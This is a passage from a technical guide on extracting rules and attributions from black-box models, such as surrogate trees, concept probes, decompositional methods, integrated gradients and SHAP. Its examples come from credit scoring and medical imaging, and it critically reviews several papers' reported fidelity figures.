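Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a more realistic distribution, a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Features are still independent within a cluster, but one cluster can hold applicants with low income and low savings while another holds those with high values of both. At each node, the algorithm draws new samples directly from the parts of the clusters that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node. An older method, born-again trees, sampled from the whole distribution and discarded samples that did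 not meet the conditions, so it had too few samples deep in the tree.

This method's trees matched the model more closely than those of CART, a standard tree algorithm, in all 12 comparisons, though most gains were modest. For classification, the measure of fidelity was the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0.945 with CART to 0.957 with this method for a random forest (an ensemble of trees) that predicted breast cancer, and from 0.818 to 0.900 for one that predicted prostate cancer.

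Bastani and colleagues also prove that, as the number of samples per node grows, the extracted tree converges on the tree that the same algorithm would build from unlimited samples. This result concerns stability more than fidelity. Even with unlimited samples, the algorithm's tree for the example scorer would still cut first at x1 = 0.5 and need many leaves.

Their most useful case is a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features of patients' records. In one branch of the extracted 31-node tree, patients over 50 with high cholesterol were rated as low risk if they had a nail infection or one of several other unrelated diagnoses. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice, while the others had not. The forest itself had this pattern, so anyone using it to target preventive care would have passed over patients who needed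 that care. None of the branch's features was among the forest's 40 most influential, so a ranking of features would have missed the problem. However, the forest was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the true diagnoses, so the case better supports using extracted trees to find a model's faults than using them to give patients reasons.

### Many features, text and images

Decision trees work poorly on data in which thousands of features each matter a little. For example, a bank that scores customers on their card payments may have one feature per merchant. Most customers have never paid most merchants, so a split on one merchant separates only a few customers from the rest. Splitting text on a single word has the same problem, and in images a pixel means nothing by itself.

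In *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) group such features before growing the tree. An algorithm finds features that often occur together, such as Facebook pages that the same people like, and assigns each feature to a single group, called a metafeature. A person's value for a metafeature is the share of their activity that falls into that group. Only the tree uses the metafeatures, while the model still uses the original features.

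Ramon and colleagues compared the two kinds of tree on nine datasets with between 1,682 and 190,991 features, allowing at most five conditions per rule. Metafeatures raised fidelity on eight of the datasets, and the average gain across all nine was 6 points. The largest gain, from 63% to 84%, was for a model that predicted which Flickr photographs would attract comments. Only about 37% of the photographs were popular, so a tree that always predicts "unpopular" would also score about 63%. The tree with 63% fidelity had an F1 score of 0.008, which means it found almost none of the popular photographs.

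Stability did not improve significantly, partly because each new sample of the data can produce different groups. It was generally better with few groups than with many. The main results concern logistic regression, a weighted sum that is hard to read only because it has so many weights. A neural network might be harder to match. Nobody tested whether people could understand the groups. Groups defined by experts are easier to name, but they helped on only one of the two datasets that had them. On the other, where the groups were film genres, fidelity fell from 76% to 71%.

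Image models usually call for rules over named concepts instead of grouped pixels.

### Correlated inputs and unstable splits

When two inputs carry nearly the same information, as income and savings may, small differences in the sample can determine which one a tree splits on first, which in turn changes the splits below it.

Larger samples reduce this problem but do not remove it. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counted how often two trees had exactly the same feature and threshold at a given position. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of the positions matched, and with 20,000, 67% did. For born-again trees, the figures were only 22% and 25%. Even with the larger sample, about a third of the positions still varied with the sample drawn, so a bank that publishes one such tree should know how much of it would change in a second extraction.

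*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) deals with correlated inputs by grouping them. Here "concept" means a group of related variables, such as all measures of employment, rather than a property that a component has to predict. Experts can define the groups, or an algorithm can group variables whose correlation is at least 0.9. The method otherwise works like TREPAN, except that each m-of-n test may only use variables from one group. A reader can then see that a split is about the labour market before working through the details.

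Renard and colleagues tested the Concept Tree, which groups input variables, on a random forest that used 134 monthly economic indicators to predict whether US unemployment would rise. With one condition per split, its fidelity was 65% with expert groups and 71% with automatic ones, compared with 74% for TREPAN. With up to three conditions per split, its fidelity was 76% and 75%, compared with TREPAN's 72%. The results varied by 4 to 9 points between test rounds, too much to show that either method is more faithful. Renard and colleagues judged readability themselves and did not measure stability, although stability is the main reason to expect grouping to help.

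### Shorter rule sets: CORTEX and NeuroRule

CORTEX (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) is a tree method that aims to produce shorter rules. It assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake, with higher penalties for mistakes on rare outputs. It then labels each leaf with the output that has the lowest penalty, even if another output is more common there.

This can lower fidelity. Suppose a model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants. Under the default formula, treating one of the 100 refusals as an approval costs 1,000/100 = 10, and treating an approval as a refusal costs 1,000/900 = 1.11. A leaf with 85 approvals and 15 refusals would then cost 150 if labelled "approve" and about 94 if labelled "refuse". CORTEX therefore labels it "refuse", which differs from the model's decision for 85 of the 100 applicants in the leaf. A hospital looking for a rare disease might want this, but a lender describing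 its scorer would have to change the costs.

Kopanja and colleagues compared CORTEX with five other methods on eight public datasets. For a neural network trained on credit data, CORTEX produced 12 rules with 4.4 conditions each and 87.5% fidelity. An ordinary tree, weighted for the rarer output, produced 38 rules with 6.9 conditions each and 100% fidelity.

These fidelity figures are probably too high. The surrogates were built from the test data and apparently scored on the same cases, which would explain why the ordinary tree reached exactly 100% on all eight datasets. The comparison with TREPAN is also doubtful. TREPAN's average number of rules lies between 1,505 and 1,530 on every dataset, despite their differences, which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a property of the method. The reduction in size compared with an ordinary tree is more believable, but the resulting loss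 of fidelity on new cases is unknown.

NeuroRule, the method of Kodavanti and colleagues, produces a set of rules instead of a tree. It starts with 100 candidate rule sets, scores each by how often it agrees with the network, and combines and alters the better ones over 200 generations. Rewarding brevity as well cut the average rule set from 39–197 conditions to 1.5–14, depending on the dataset. Several rules can apply to the same patient, whereas a tree assigns each patient to a single path. Each rule that applies adds a weight to the output it supports, and the output with the highest total is chosen, so tracing a decision involves adding up the weights.

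The paper reports how often the short rule sets agreed with the true diagnoses but not how often they agreed with the network (their fidelity). The accuracy figures still put some limits on fidelity. In one breast cancer test, the network was right about every ordinary patient and the rules were right about 94.7% of them, so fidelity on these patients was 94.7%. For patients with extreme values, the network was right in 75.9% of cases and the rules in 92.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of these patients. Kodavanti and colleagues present the rules' higher accuracy as a strength, but for someone who has to explain the network, it is a warning sign, as Zhou described.

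### Exact conversion of a network

Threshold rules represent slanted boundaries poorly, but a tree can represent them well if its tests use weighted sums. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, use such tests to convert a whole network into a tree that gives the same output for every input. The conversion requires access to the weights and works for networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind today. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise.

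Each unit is therefore either on or off, and once we know which units are on, the rest of the network is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree tests the units of the first layer one by one, then those of the next layer, and ends with a test on the output. The example scorer has no hidden units, so its exact tree has one test and two leaves.

The obstacle is the size of the tree. A network with N hidden units has up to 2ᴺ combinations of on and off units, or about 280 trillion for the small networks in the NeuroRule experiments, which had 48 hidden units. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the tree may still be far too large for anyone to read. Each test in it is also as hard to interpret as a unit of the original network.

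*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) shows how large an exact description becomes when it uses ordinary conditions. The method produces a list of rules instead of a tree. It requires inputs with a few fixed categories, so Lal and Mithal first cut each numerical feature into three ranges. The networks had only nine hidden units. The table gives the number of rules for one of the two outputs, then the number left after dropping rules that matched no training case. It also includes, for comparison, a tree built by a simplified version of TREPAN that made no extra queries.

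| Dataset | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity of tree | Fidelity of tree where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

Even the shortened lists are too long to read from start to finish. On the car data, the 163 rules matched the network slightly less often than the tree did. Lal and Mithal suggest that a training penalty like the one Schaaf and colleagues used could reduce the number of rules, but adding one would again mean retraining the model.

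The last column matters most to a lender. The tree was less faithful on cases that the network got wrong, and on the car data it matched the network in fewer than 40% of them. That network was 96% accurate, so such cases were few and an average over all cases would hide this weakness. But wrongly refused applicants are the most likely to demand an explanation.

Rules that agree exactly with the network can still be an unreliable guide to which features it uses. To save computing, NN2Rules considers the features in a fixed order and has to begin every rule with a condition on the first one. If that feature were the applicant's sex, it would appear in every rule, even if it had no effect on the network's output. A reviewer would have to compare pairs of applicants who differ only in sex to find out whether it changes any decision.

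## Extracting rules over named concepts

Rules over named concepts, such as "irregular border", are mainly useful for models whose inputs are photographs or free text. The concepts are themselves predicted from the input, so the analyst has to test those predictions as well as the rules.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network that reads photographs of skin lesions and outputs "refer" or "do not refer".

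1. Define the concepts. Dermatologists list the properties that would justify a referral, such as an irregular border, uneven colour and a large diameter, and write down what counts as each.
2. Label examples. The dermatologists mark which concepts appear in each of a sample of photographs, and the analyst sets some of these aside for testing.
3. Train the concept predictors. The analyst runs the labelled photographs through the network, records the activations of one or more layers, and trains a simple classifier for each concept on those activations. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. A classifier trained on pixels would show what is in the photograph, but not what the network has registered.
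4. Learn the rules. The analyst runs the probes on many unlabelled photographs, pairs the predicted concepts with the network's outputs, and fits a small tree or rule set. As with a surrogate tree, the target is the network's output and not the true diagnosis.
5. Test the parts and the whole. The analyst compares each probe with the dermatologists' labels, the rules with the network's outputs when the concepts are correct, and the complete chain with the network on fresh photographs.

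The third step requires the network's activations, so a hospital that has only a query interface cannot carry it out.

Some "concepts" in the literature have no name chosen by an expert. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish human-defined concepts from clusters of similar cases that a network has learned, typical training examples, and phrases taken from written descriptions of a class. Human-defined concepts suit a regulated setting best, because their meaning is fixed before the analysis starts and a reviewer can test the probes against it. With a cluster, someone has to choose a name after the network has learned it, and two people may choose different names.

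### Explaining an existing model or building a new one

Post-hoc methods search for concepts inside a trained model without changing it. A concept bottleneck model is a new model with the concepts built in. To make one, developers resize a layer of a network so that it has one unit per concept, then retrain the network so that each unit predicts its concept. The layers after it use only the predicted concepts. Rules over those concepts explain the new model's decisions but not those of the network it replaces, so a hospital that wants to keep its approved device needs a post-hoc method.

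Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, are the best-known post-hoc tool. The analyst collects the network's activations for photographs with and without an irregular border and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector at right angles to that boundary points towards "more irregular border". The analyst then counts how often a small step along this vector raises the network's score for "refer" across many photographs. The result ranks concepts by influence, but it is not yet a rule because it contains no conditions. The linear boundary can still serve as a probe in the third step above.

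Other post-hoc methods do produce rules. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) reads concepts from the hidden activations of an image network and fits a shallow decision tree to them. *Cause and Effect* (2021) adds a filter that allows only concepts with accurate probes to appear in the tree.

The most fully documented example is concept-based model extraction (CME), which Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) presented in *Now You See Me (CME)*. CME trains a probe for each concept on every layer and keeps the most accurate one, since a network may represent colour in an early layer and shape in a later one. It needs concept labels for only some of its training cases, whereas a concept bottleneck model needs them for all. CME then predicts the output from the concepts using either a decision tree or a weighted sum, but only the tree gives rules.

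Kazhdan and colleagues began with artificial images of simple shapes, where they knew exactly which concepts each network needed. One network recognised the shape, the other the combination of shape and size, and both were always right. With concept labels for only 100 images, the extracted models reached a fidelity of 100% and 99.3%. An older method that reads yes/no concepts from a single layer reached 24.5% and 38.3%.

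The second test used photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes/no concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. It used concept labels for 3,000 photographs, 15 per species. Fidelity was 74.4%, so the extracted model named a different species from the network for about one photograph in four. This is far better than chance with 200 possible answers, but too low for the extracted model to be used to explain a decision.

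The bird test also shows that one model can agree with another without explaining it, since two models that are usually right will usually agree even if they reach their answers differently. A concept bottleneck model trained for the same task, but not built to imitate the network, agreed with the network on 77.5% of the photographs, slightly more than CME's extracted model did.

### How errors combine

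Suppose the three probes in the skin example are right for 95%, 92% and 90% of photographs, and the rule, when given correct concepts, matches the network for 96%. If the errors are independent, all four steps are right in

0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.96 = 75.5%

of cases. In practice a blurred photograph may mislead all three probes at once, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. The worst case is that no two errors ever fall on the same photograph. The error rates of 5%, 8%, 10% and 4% then add up to 27%, so all steps are right in at least 73% of cases, however the errors are related. If they overlap as much as possible, the share rises to 90%.

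The final output can still match the network's when a step goes wrong. Suppose the rule is "refer if at least two of the three concepts are present", the probes' errors are independent, and each probe is equally accurate whether or not its concept is present. If the rule itself adds no errors, the chain outputs "refer" for 98.4% of lesions that have all three concepts, because it can miss one and still refer. For lesions with only an irregular border and uneven colour, the figure is 88.6%. A clinic that sees many borderline lesions would therefore measure lower fidelity than one that sees mostly clear cases, even with identical probes and rules, and testing the probes and the rule separately would not reveal this difference.

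Among lesions with all three concepts, exactly one probe is wrong in 19.7% of cases while the output is still right. The end-to-end test does not detect these errors. In such cases, the patient would receive the correct result with a false statement about her lesion.

Testing each probe separately also locates faults. If fidelity drops after the hospital buys new cameras, the end-to-end test shows only that something has changed, while the probe tests might show that "uneven colour" has fallen from 92% to 70%. A modular audit therefore needs both kinds of test.

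When there are many concepts, a single case can contain several errors even if the average score per concept is good. Kazhdan and colleagues found that CME's probes on the bird data had an average F1 score of 86.3%, yet got four or more of the 112 concepts wrong in a quarter of the test photographs. Because the average doesn't show how many errors fall on the same case, a firm should also ask its analysts for that number.

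### Missing concepts and faulty labels

If the network relies on something that isn't on the list, no rule over the listed concepts can match it fully. Kazhdan and colleagues infer that this happened with the birds, because even the concept bottleneck model, trained with all the concept labels, identified only 75.7% of them correctly, compared with the network's 82.7%. Their inference is plausible but not certain, because a simple probe can fail to read a concept that the network represents in a complicated way.

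They also replaced predicted concepts with the true labels, starting with the most important. With 32 concepts corrected, accuracy rose above 96%. This identifies the probes most worth improving to build a better bird classifier, but it does not make the explanation more faithful. The network is right for only 82.7% of photographs, so a model that is right for 96% must disagree with it on at least 13%. To explain the network, the experts would do better to examine the cases where the chain and the network disagree and look for concepts missing from the list.

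The labels can be wrong. In the cleaned bird data, a majority vote sets the concepts for each species, so a photograph that hides the belly is still labelled with the species' belly colour. A probe that correctly finds no visible belly then counts as wrong. The labels also almost identify the species, which helps explain the accuracy of 96%. In a hospital, two dermatologists can label the same photographs independently. If they agree on "irregular border" only 85% of the time, a probe that matches one of them in 95% of cases has probably learned that doctor's habits, and the definition needs refining before anyone uses it in rules.

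### Leakage and unused concepts

Leakage means that a concept's predicted value carries information about something other than the concept. A probe usually outputs a score, such as 0.83, instead of a yes or no. Suppose doctors tend to photograph worrying lesions next to a ruler, and the "irregular border" score is slightly higher when a ruler is in the picture. The rule "refer if the irregular-border score exceeds 0.9" then partly tests for a ruler, although it reads as a rule about borders. The risk is greater in a concept bottleneck model whose concepts and output are trained together, because training can push extra information that helps predict the output into the scores.

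Many recent concept models represent each concept with an embedding, a long list of numbers, which leaves even more room for this. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) points out that such embeddings have no clear meaning. Its Deep Concept Reasoner uses them only to construct a rule, then applies the rule to the concepts' truth values. The embeddings don't appear in the rule's conditions, but they still influence which rule each case receives, so a reviewer also has to examine how each rule was chosen.

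A simpler repair is to round every score to yes or no before learning the rules. This leaves little room for extra information, but it loses some fidelity if the network responds to the degree of irregularity. Developers can also train the concept predictors first and leave them unchanged while training the rest, as in the bottleneck model for the birds. To check for leakage, an analyst can predict the output once from the true concept labels and once from the predicted values. If the predicted values work better, they must contain extra information. On the bird data they did much worse (75.7%, against 96.4% for the true labels), so there was no sign of leakage, though large prediction errors could conceal a small amount.

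A probe can also find a concept that the network never uses. The skin network may encode whether a ruler is present without this affecting its referrals. If rulers appear mainly beside lesions that the network refers, the rule learner may still include "ruler present" as a condition. The rule would then have high fidelity but give a false reason for the referrals, which is a failure of internal fidelity. In the test with artificial shapes, CME's probes were accurate only for the concepts that the networks' task required, but those networks had been trained from scratch on one narrow task. A large network pretrained to recognise everyday objects probably encodes much more information than its current task requires.

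To fix this, the analyst changes the concept, either in the photograph or along its vector in the activations, and checks whether the output changes as the rule predicts. Concept activation vectors do this for small changes. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (2025) introduces VisionLogic, which writes rules over hidden units and links those units to visual concepts using human annotations and boxes drawn on the images. It includes causal checks in the extraction process to reject coincidental links. The rules reportedly keep most of the network's ability to distinguish classes, but they still leave some of its behaviour unexplained.

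### Rules through hidden layers

Decompositional methods use the same activations but don't require anyone to name or label concepts. Most produce rules over the original inputs, so they suit tables of credit or clinical data, where the inputs already have names.

DeepRED, published in 2016, works backwards through the network. A tree first predicts the output from the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if unit 3 exceeds 0.4 and unit 7 is below 0.1, approve". More trees then predict each of these conditions from the layer before, and so on down to the inputs. The number of rules can grow quickly when the algorithm combines them across layers. If a rule has three conditions and each can be met in four ways, substitution produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, and the next layer multiplies them again. REM-D, a later version, uses less memory but has the same problem.

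*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids the multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE. It treats all the conditions of a hidden-layer rule as a single yes/no question and learns rules that predict directly from the inputs when the answer is yes. If there are four ways to get a yes, the result is four rules instead of 64. ECLAIRE does this for each layer separately, then pools the rules and combines their predictions by voting.

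*CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) starts with a rule set learned from inputs and outputs alone. It then uses each hidden layer to predict where those rules fail, and adds a new rule only if doing so raises fidelity. It replaces the tree algorithm with column generation, an optimisation method that penalises extra rules and conditions.

The table shows fidelity, average number of rules and run time. The DeepRED results come from a variant with a newer tree algorithm, and the published CGXplain results do not include run times.

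| Dataset | Surrogate tree | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 92.4%, 4 rules |
| Breast cancer, receptor type | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 94.7%, 6 rules |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s | 89.6%, 7 rules |
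| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 91.5%, 7 rules |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | – |
| Letter recognition | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | – |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED. Its advantage over the surrogate tree is much smaller, between 0.1 and 2 points on the cancer and physics data, and it did worse than the tree on letters. The tissue-type results are weak evidence about any method, because 91.3% of the patients belong to one class and always predicting that class would score about as well. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also report only the best result for each method after trying several settings, so a firm's results on its own data will probably be somewhat lower.

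XOR is only an apparent exception. The surrogate tree failed on it because of how it searches, and a better search fixed the problem without access to the weights. In XOR, the output is 1 if exactly one of two features exceeds 0.5, and eight other features are irrelevant. Cutting on either relevant feature alone leaves both groups evenly mixed, so an algorithm that chooses one cut at a time has no basis for choosing either. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took ECLAIRE's success on XOR as evidence for using hidden layers, but the version of CGXplain that does not use them also reached 92.4%, with the same four rules.

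The same pattern holds on Hemker and colleagues' other data, where the hidden layers added 0.5 to 1.3 points to CGXplain's fidelity. The gain tended to be larger where the network was less accurate. A bank that can only query a vendor's model would lose little fidelity by using the version without hidden layers.

One of their datasets contains 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, which is close to a lender's problem. With five rules, CGXplain matched the network for 92.4% of applicants, so about one in 13 would get a different outcome. ECLAIRE used 161 rules. Its printed fidelity of 66.5% and accuracy of 84.9% are probably swapped, because the network was only just over 70% accurate and rules trained to copy it are unlikely to beat it by 14 points. If so, ECLAIRE's fidelity was about 85%. Column generation trained directly on the true outcomes was 70.6% accurate, roughly as good as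 the network, with about three rules, so this lender might not need the network.

The methods also differ in stability. On XOR, the number of DeepRED rules varied between test rounds by more than its own average, because small differences between trees multiply when the algorithm joins them. ECLAIRE's count varied by about a fifth. CGXplain returned the same rules when Hemker and colleagues repeated the extraction with other random seeds on the same network and data, but this does not show that the rules would stay the same with a new sample of applicants. They also ranked features by their importance in the rules and compared the ranking with those that SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and LIME produced for the network. CGXplain's ranking was closer to these than ECLAIRE's on all five datasets. That is some evidence of internal fidelity, but it depends on SHAP and LIME describing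 the network accurately.

Wang and Paschke (2023) present EDICT in *Extracting Interpretable Hierarchical Rules from Deep Neural Networks’ Latent Space*. EDICT arranges decision trees in a hierarchy to find concepts the network has learned. They report faster extraction and more readable rules than earlier decompositional methods, with competitive fidelity. Because the network learned these concepts itself, an expert would still have to determine what each one means.

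Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep the hidden layers in the explanation instead of substituting them away. The result is a logic program whose rules lead from inputs to hidden units to output. For a small network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, the program has six rules:

- the output is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise;
- that unit is at most −0.372 if a certain unit in the first layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746;
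- the first-layer unit is at most 0.223 when both inputs are off, and above 0.746 when both are on.

Each of the first three items stands for two rules. The program grows only in proportion to the network. An engineer can trace a decision through every layer, but a loan officer could not use a threshold like "above 0.746".

Trieu and Son tested the method on two artificial datasets and did not report run times or rule counts. They judged fidelity by comparing the program's accuracy with the network's, not by checking whether the two agree case by case. On the harder dataset, one network was 91.9% accurate and its program 83.4%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of cases. Their results are also a reason to be cautious about ECLAIRE, whose accuracy on XOR ranged from 99.5% in one test round to about 65% in another when they applied it to networks with a single hidden layer.

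El Mekkaoui and colleagues report that most extraction methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers, and they recommend methods that ignore the internals for deeper networks. The fidelity figures support this recommendation, since reading the hidden layers has added little to how often the rules match the network's output. Reading them is worthwhile when a reviewer needs to know how the network reaches its output.

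### Rules over features inside language models

A language model that reads loan applications has no short table of inputs, and experts may not be able to list its concepts in advance. One approach is to find the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and name them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and names it, for example, "missed payment". An analyst could then write the rule "if 'missed payment' is active and 'dispute resolved' is not, flag the application".

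Naming features afterwards makes validation harder. The texts that activate a feature most strongly may have several things in common, and the name may describe the wrong one. A reviewer would need to test the name on new texts, including near misses such as an application that mentions a payment made on time. The reviewer would also have to switch the feature off to see whether the decision changes, then measure the fidelity of the complete rules on new applications.

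The work from 2025 closest to this uses hidden activations as the conditions of its rules. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (2025) aims to extract global rules of this kind, which apply to whole sets of inputs rather than single cases, and VisionLogic attaches visual concepts to them. VisionLogic's results are for images, where an annotator can draw a box around the part that a concept refers to. In an application, the evidence for "unstable income" may be spread over three paragraphs. Success with images therefore does not show how often rules over a language model's features would match the model's decisions, or whether the features' names would be accurate. Until a bank has measured both on its own applications, it can use such rules to look for faults in the model but should not send them to applicants as reasons.

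## Using gradients to find what drives a decision

Surrogate trees and concept rules describe how a model treats many cases. Gradient-based analysis starts with one case and measures how much each input contributed to the model's output. These attributions can help an analyst check a decision, find a fault in the model or build rules.

### What a gradient measures

In the example scorer, the gradient (the rate at which the score changes with an input) is 0.6 for x1 and 0.4 for x2 for every applicant. In a neural network, the gradient varies from case to case. The analyst has to use the gradient of the score rather than that of the final decision, because the decision changes only at the boundary and so has a gradient of zero everywhere else.

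Gradients are misleading where the score has levelled off, or saturated. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the input is an applicant's savings as a multiple of some target. An applicant with twice the target gets the full score because of her savings, yet the gradient there is zero because saving slightly more or less would not change the score. An analyst relying on the gradient would conclude that savings played no part.

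### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual case. For a model F, a case x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average gradient for feature i as α goes from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the case), and the first factor is the change in the feature's value between the two. In the savings example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Savings change by 2, so their attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole score.

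The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the case's score and the baseline's. This property, called completeness, lets the analyst check the arithmetic. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation model needed up to 1,000. If the sum is too far off, the analyst adds points. A correct sum does not show that the method has divided the score sensibly among the features.

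Integrated gradients also give identical attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. With some older methods, such as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, a vendor could rebuild its network without changing any score and still change the reasons applicants receive.

### Choosing and recording the baseline

The table shows the attributions for the refused applicant at (0.4, 0.6), whose score is 0.48, under three baselines.

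| Baseline | Score of baseline | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both features, (0, 0) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Average applicant, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | −0.06 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Average approved applicant, (0.71, 0.61) | 0.67 | −0.188 | −0.004 | −0.192 |

All three rows are correct answers to different questions. The first divides up the points she earned, and the second shows why she scored below the average applicant. The third compares her with successful applicants, and x2 now counts very slightly against her.

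For a US lender, Regulation B's commentary supports using the second row, because the averages in both of its example methods are (0.5, 0.5) here. Those averages can change, however. If later applicants averaged 0.65 on x2, an identical applicant would get −0.02 for x2 instead of +0.04 from the same scorer.

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and that the network scores near zero, such as a black picture. A black baseline suits photographs of everyday objects better than photographs of skin. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel gets an attribution of zero however much the network relies on it. This is a problem for skin lesions because the darkest part may matter most to a dermatologist.

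A firm has to justify and record its baseline for each use. To reproduce an attribution, a reviewer needs the baseline values, the data used to set them, the model version and the number of points sampled on the line between the baseline and the input.

### SHAP, LIME and models without gradients

Integrated gradients do not work for tree ensembles. An ensemble's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A bank that scores applicants with a tree ensemble needs a method that uses only the model's outputs, and SHAP is a common choice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which SHAP and feature importance were British financial firms' most used explanation methods.

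SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory. It starts from the baseline, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much each switch changes the output. The change recorded for a feature can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages over all orders. For a weighted sum like the example scorer, SHAP gives the same attributions as integrated gradients when both use the same baseline.

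SHAP and integrated gradients can give different results when features interact. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero on both, and the applicant has 1 on the first and 3 on the second. SHAP switches the inputs from the baseline to the applicant's values one at a time. In either order, the first switch leaves the score at zero and the second raises it to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5. Integrated gradients follow a straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values. The first input is the smaller one along the whole line, so it gets 1 and the second gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other. A lender would have to choose, because SHAP attributes half the score to the second input and integrated gradients attribute none of it.

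SHAP also takes more computation. The number of orders grows so fast that software has to sample them, and each sampled order takes one model call per feature. Many of those calls use artificial cases that mix the applicant's values with the baseline's, such as a high income with no savings. The training data may have contained nothing like these cases, so the model's outputs for them may mean little.

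LIME, another method that needs only outputs, makes slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights describe how the original model behaves near that case. Like a plain gradient, LIME can miss a saturated feature if all the copies fall where the output is flat. Its explanations can also vary from run to run because it draws the copies at random. Sovrano and colleagues rate its stability as very low.

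### From attributions to rules

The simplest way to get rules from attributions is to look for inputs that repeatedly receive high attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. They confirmed familiar trigger phrases, such as "how many" for a number, and identified a possible new one, "total number". They also found that the network associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions, which would be a poor basis for a rule.

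With numerical inputs, an analyst can set a threshold on the attributions. Suppose x1 counts as a reason for refusal whenever its attribution, measured from the average applicant, is below −0.05. In the example scorer, this happens when x1 is below about 0.417, which suggests the rule "refuse if x1 is below 0.417". The rule covers the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), but the scorer approves about 11% of the applicants the rule covers because their x2 is high enough to compensate. The analyst still has to measure the rule's fidelity, as with any other extracted rule.

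Analysts can also cluster cases with similar attributions and write a rule for each cluster. This can separate applicants refused for low income from those refused for missed payments, even if their scores are the same. To write each rule, the analyst has to find conditions on the inputs that identify the cluster, which is itself a small rule-extraction problem.

Attributions can also guide an algorithm that learns rules. *White-box Induction From SVM Models* describes one such method, SHAP-FOIL, which *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020) applies to support vector machines, an older type of classifier, to produce a logic program. RuleSHAP, a more recent method, comes from Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, and builds on RuleFit, which grows many small trees, turns their paths into rules, and keeps the rules that best predict the model's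 output. RuleSHAP works as follows:

1. Compute SHAP values for all cases, using a baseline slightly below each feature's minimum.
2. Give each feature a weight, which is the mean size of its SHAP values plus their standard deviation, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Grow the trees so that features with larger weights are more likely to be available for a split.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the resulting rules to the model's output, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The penalty on each rule is divided by the average weight of the features in it.
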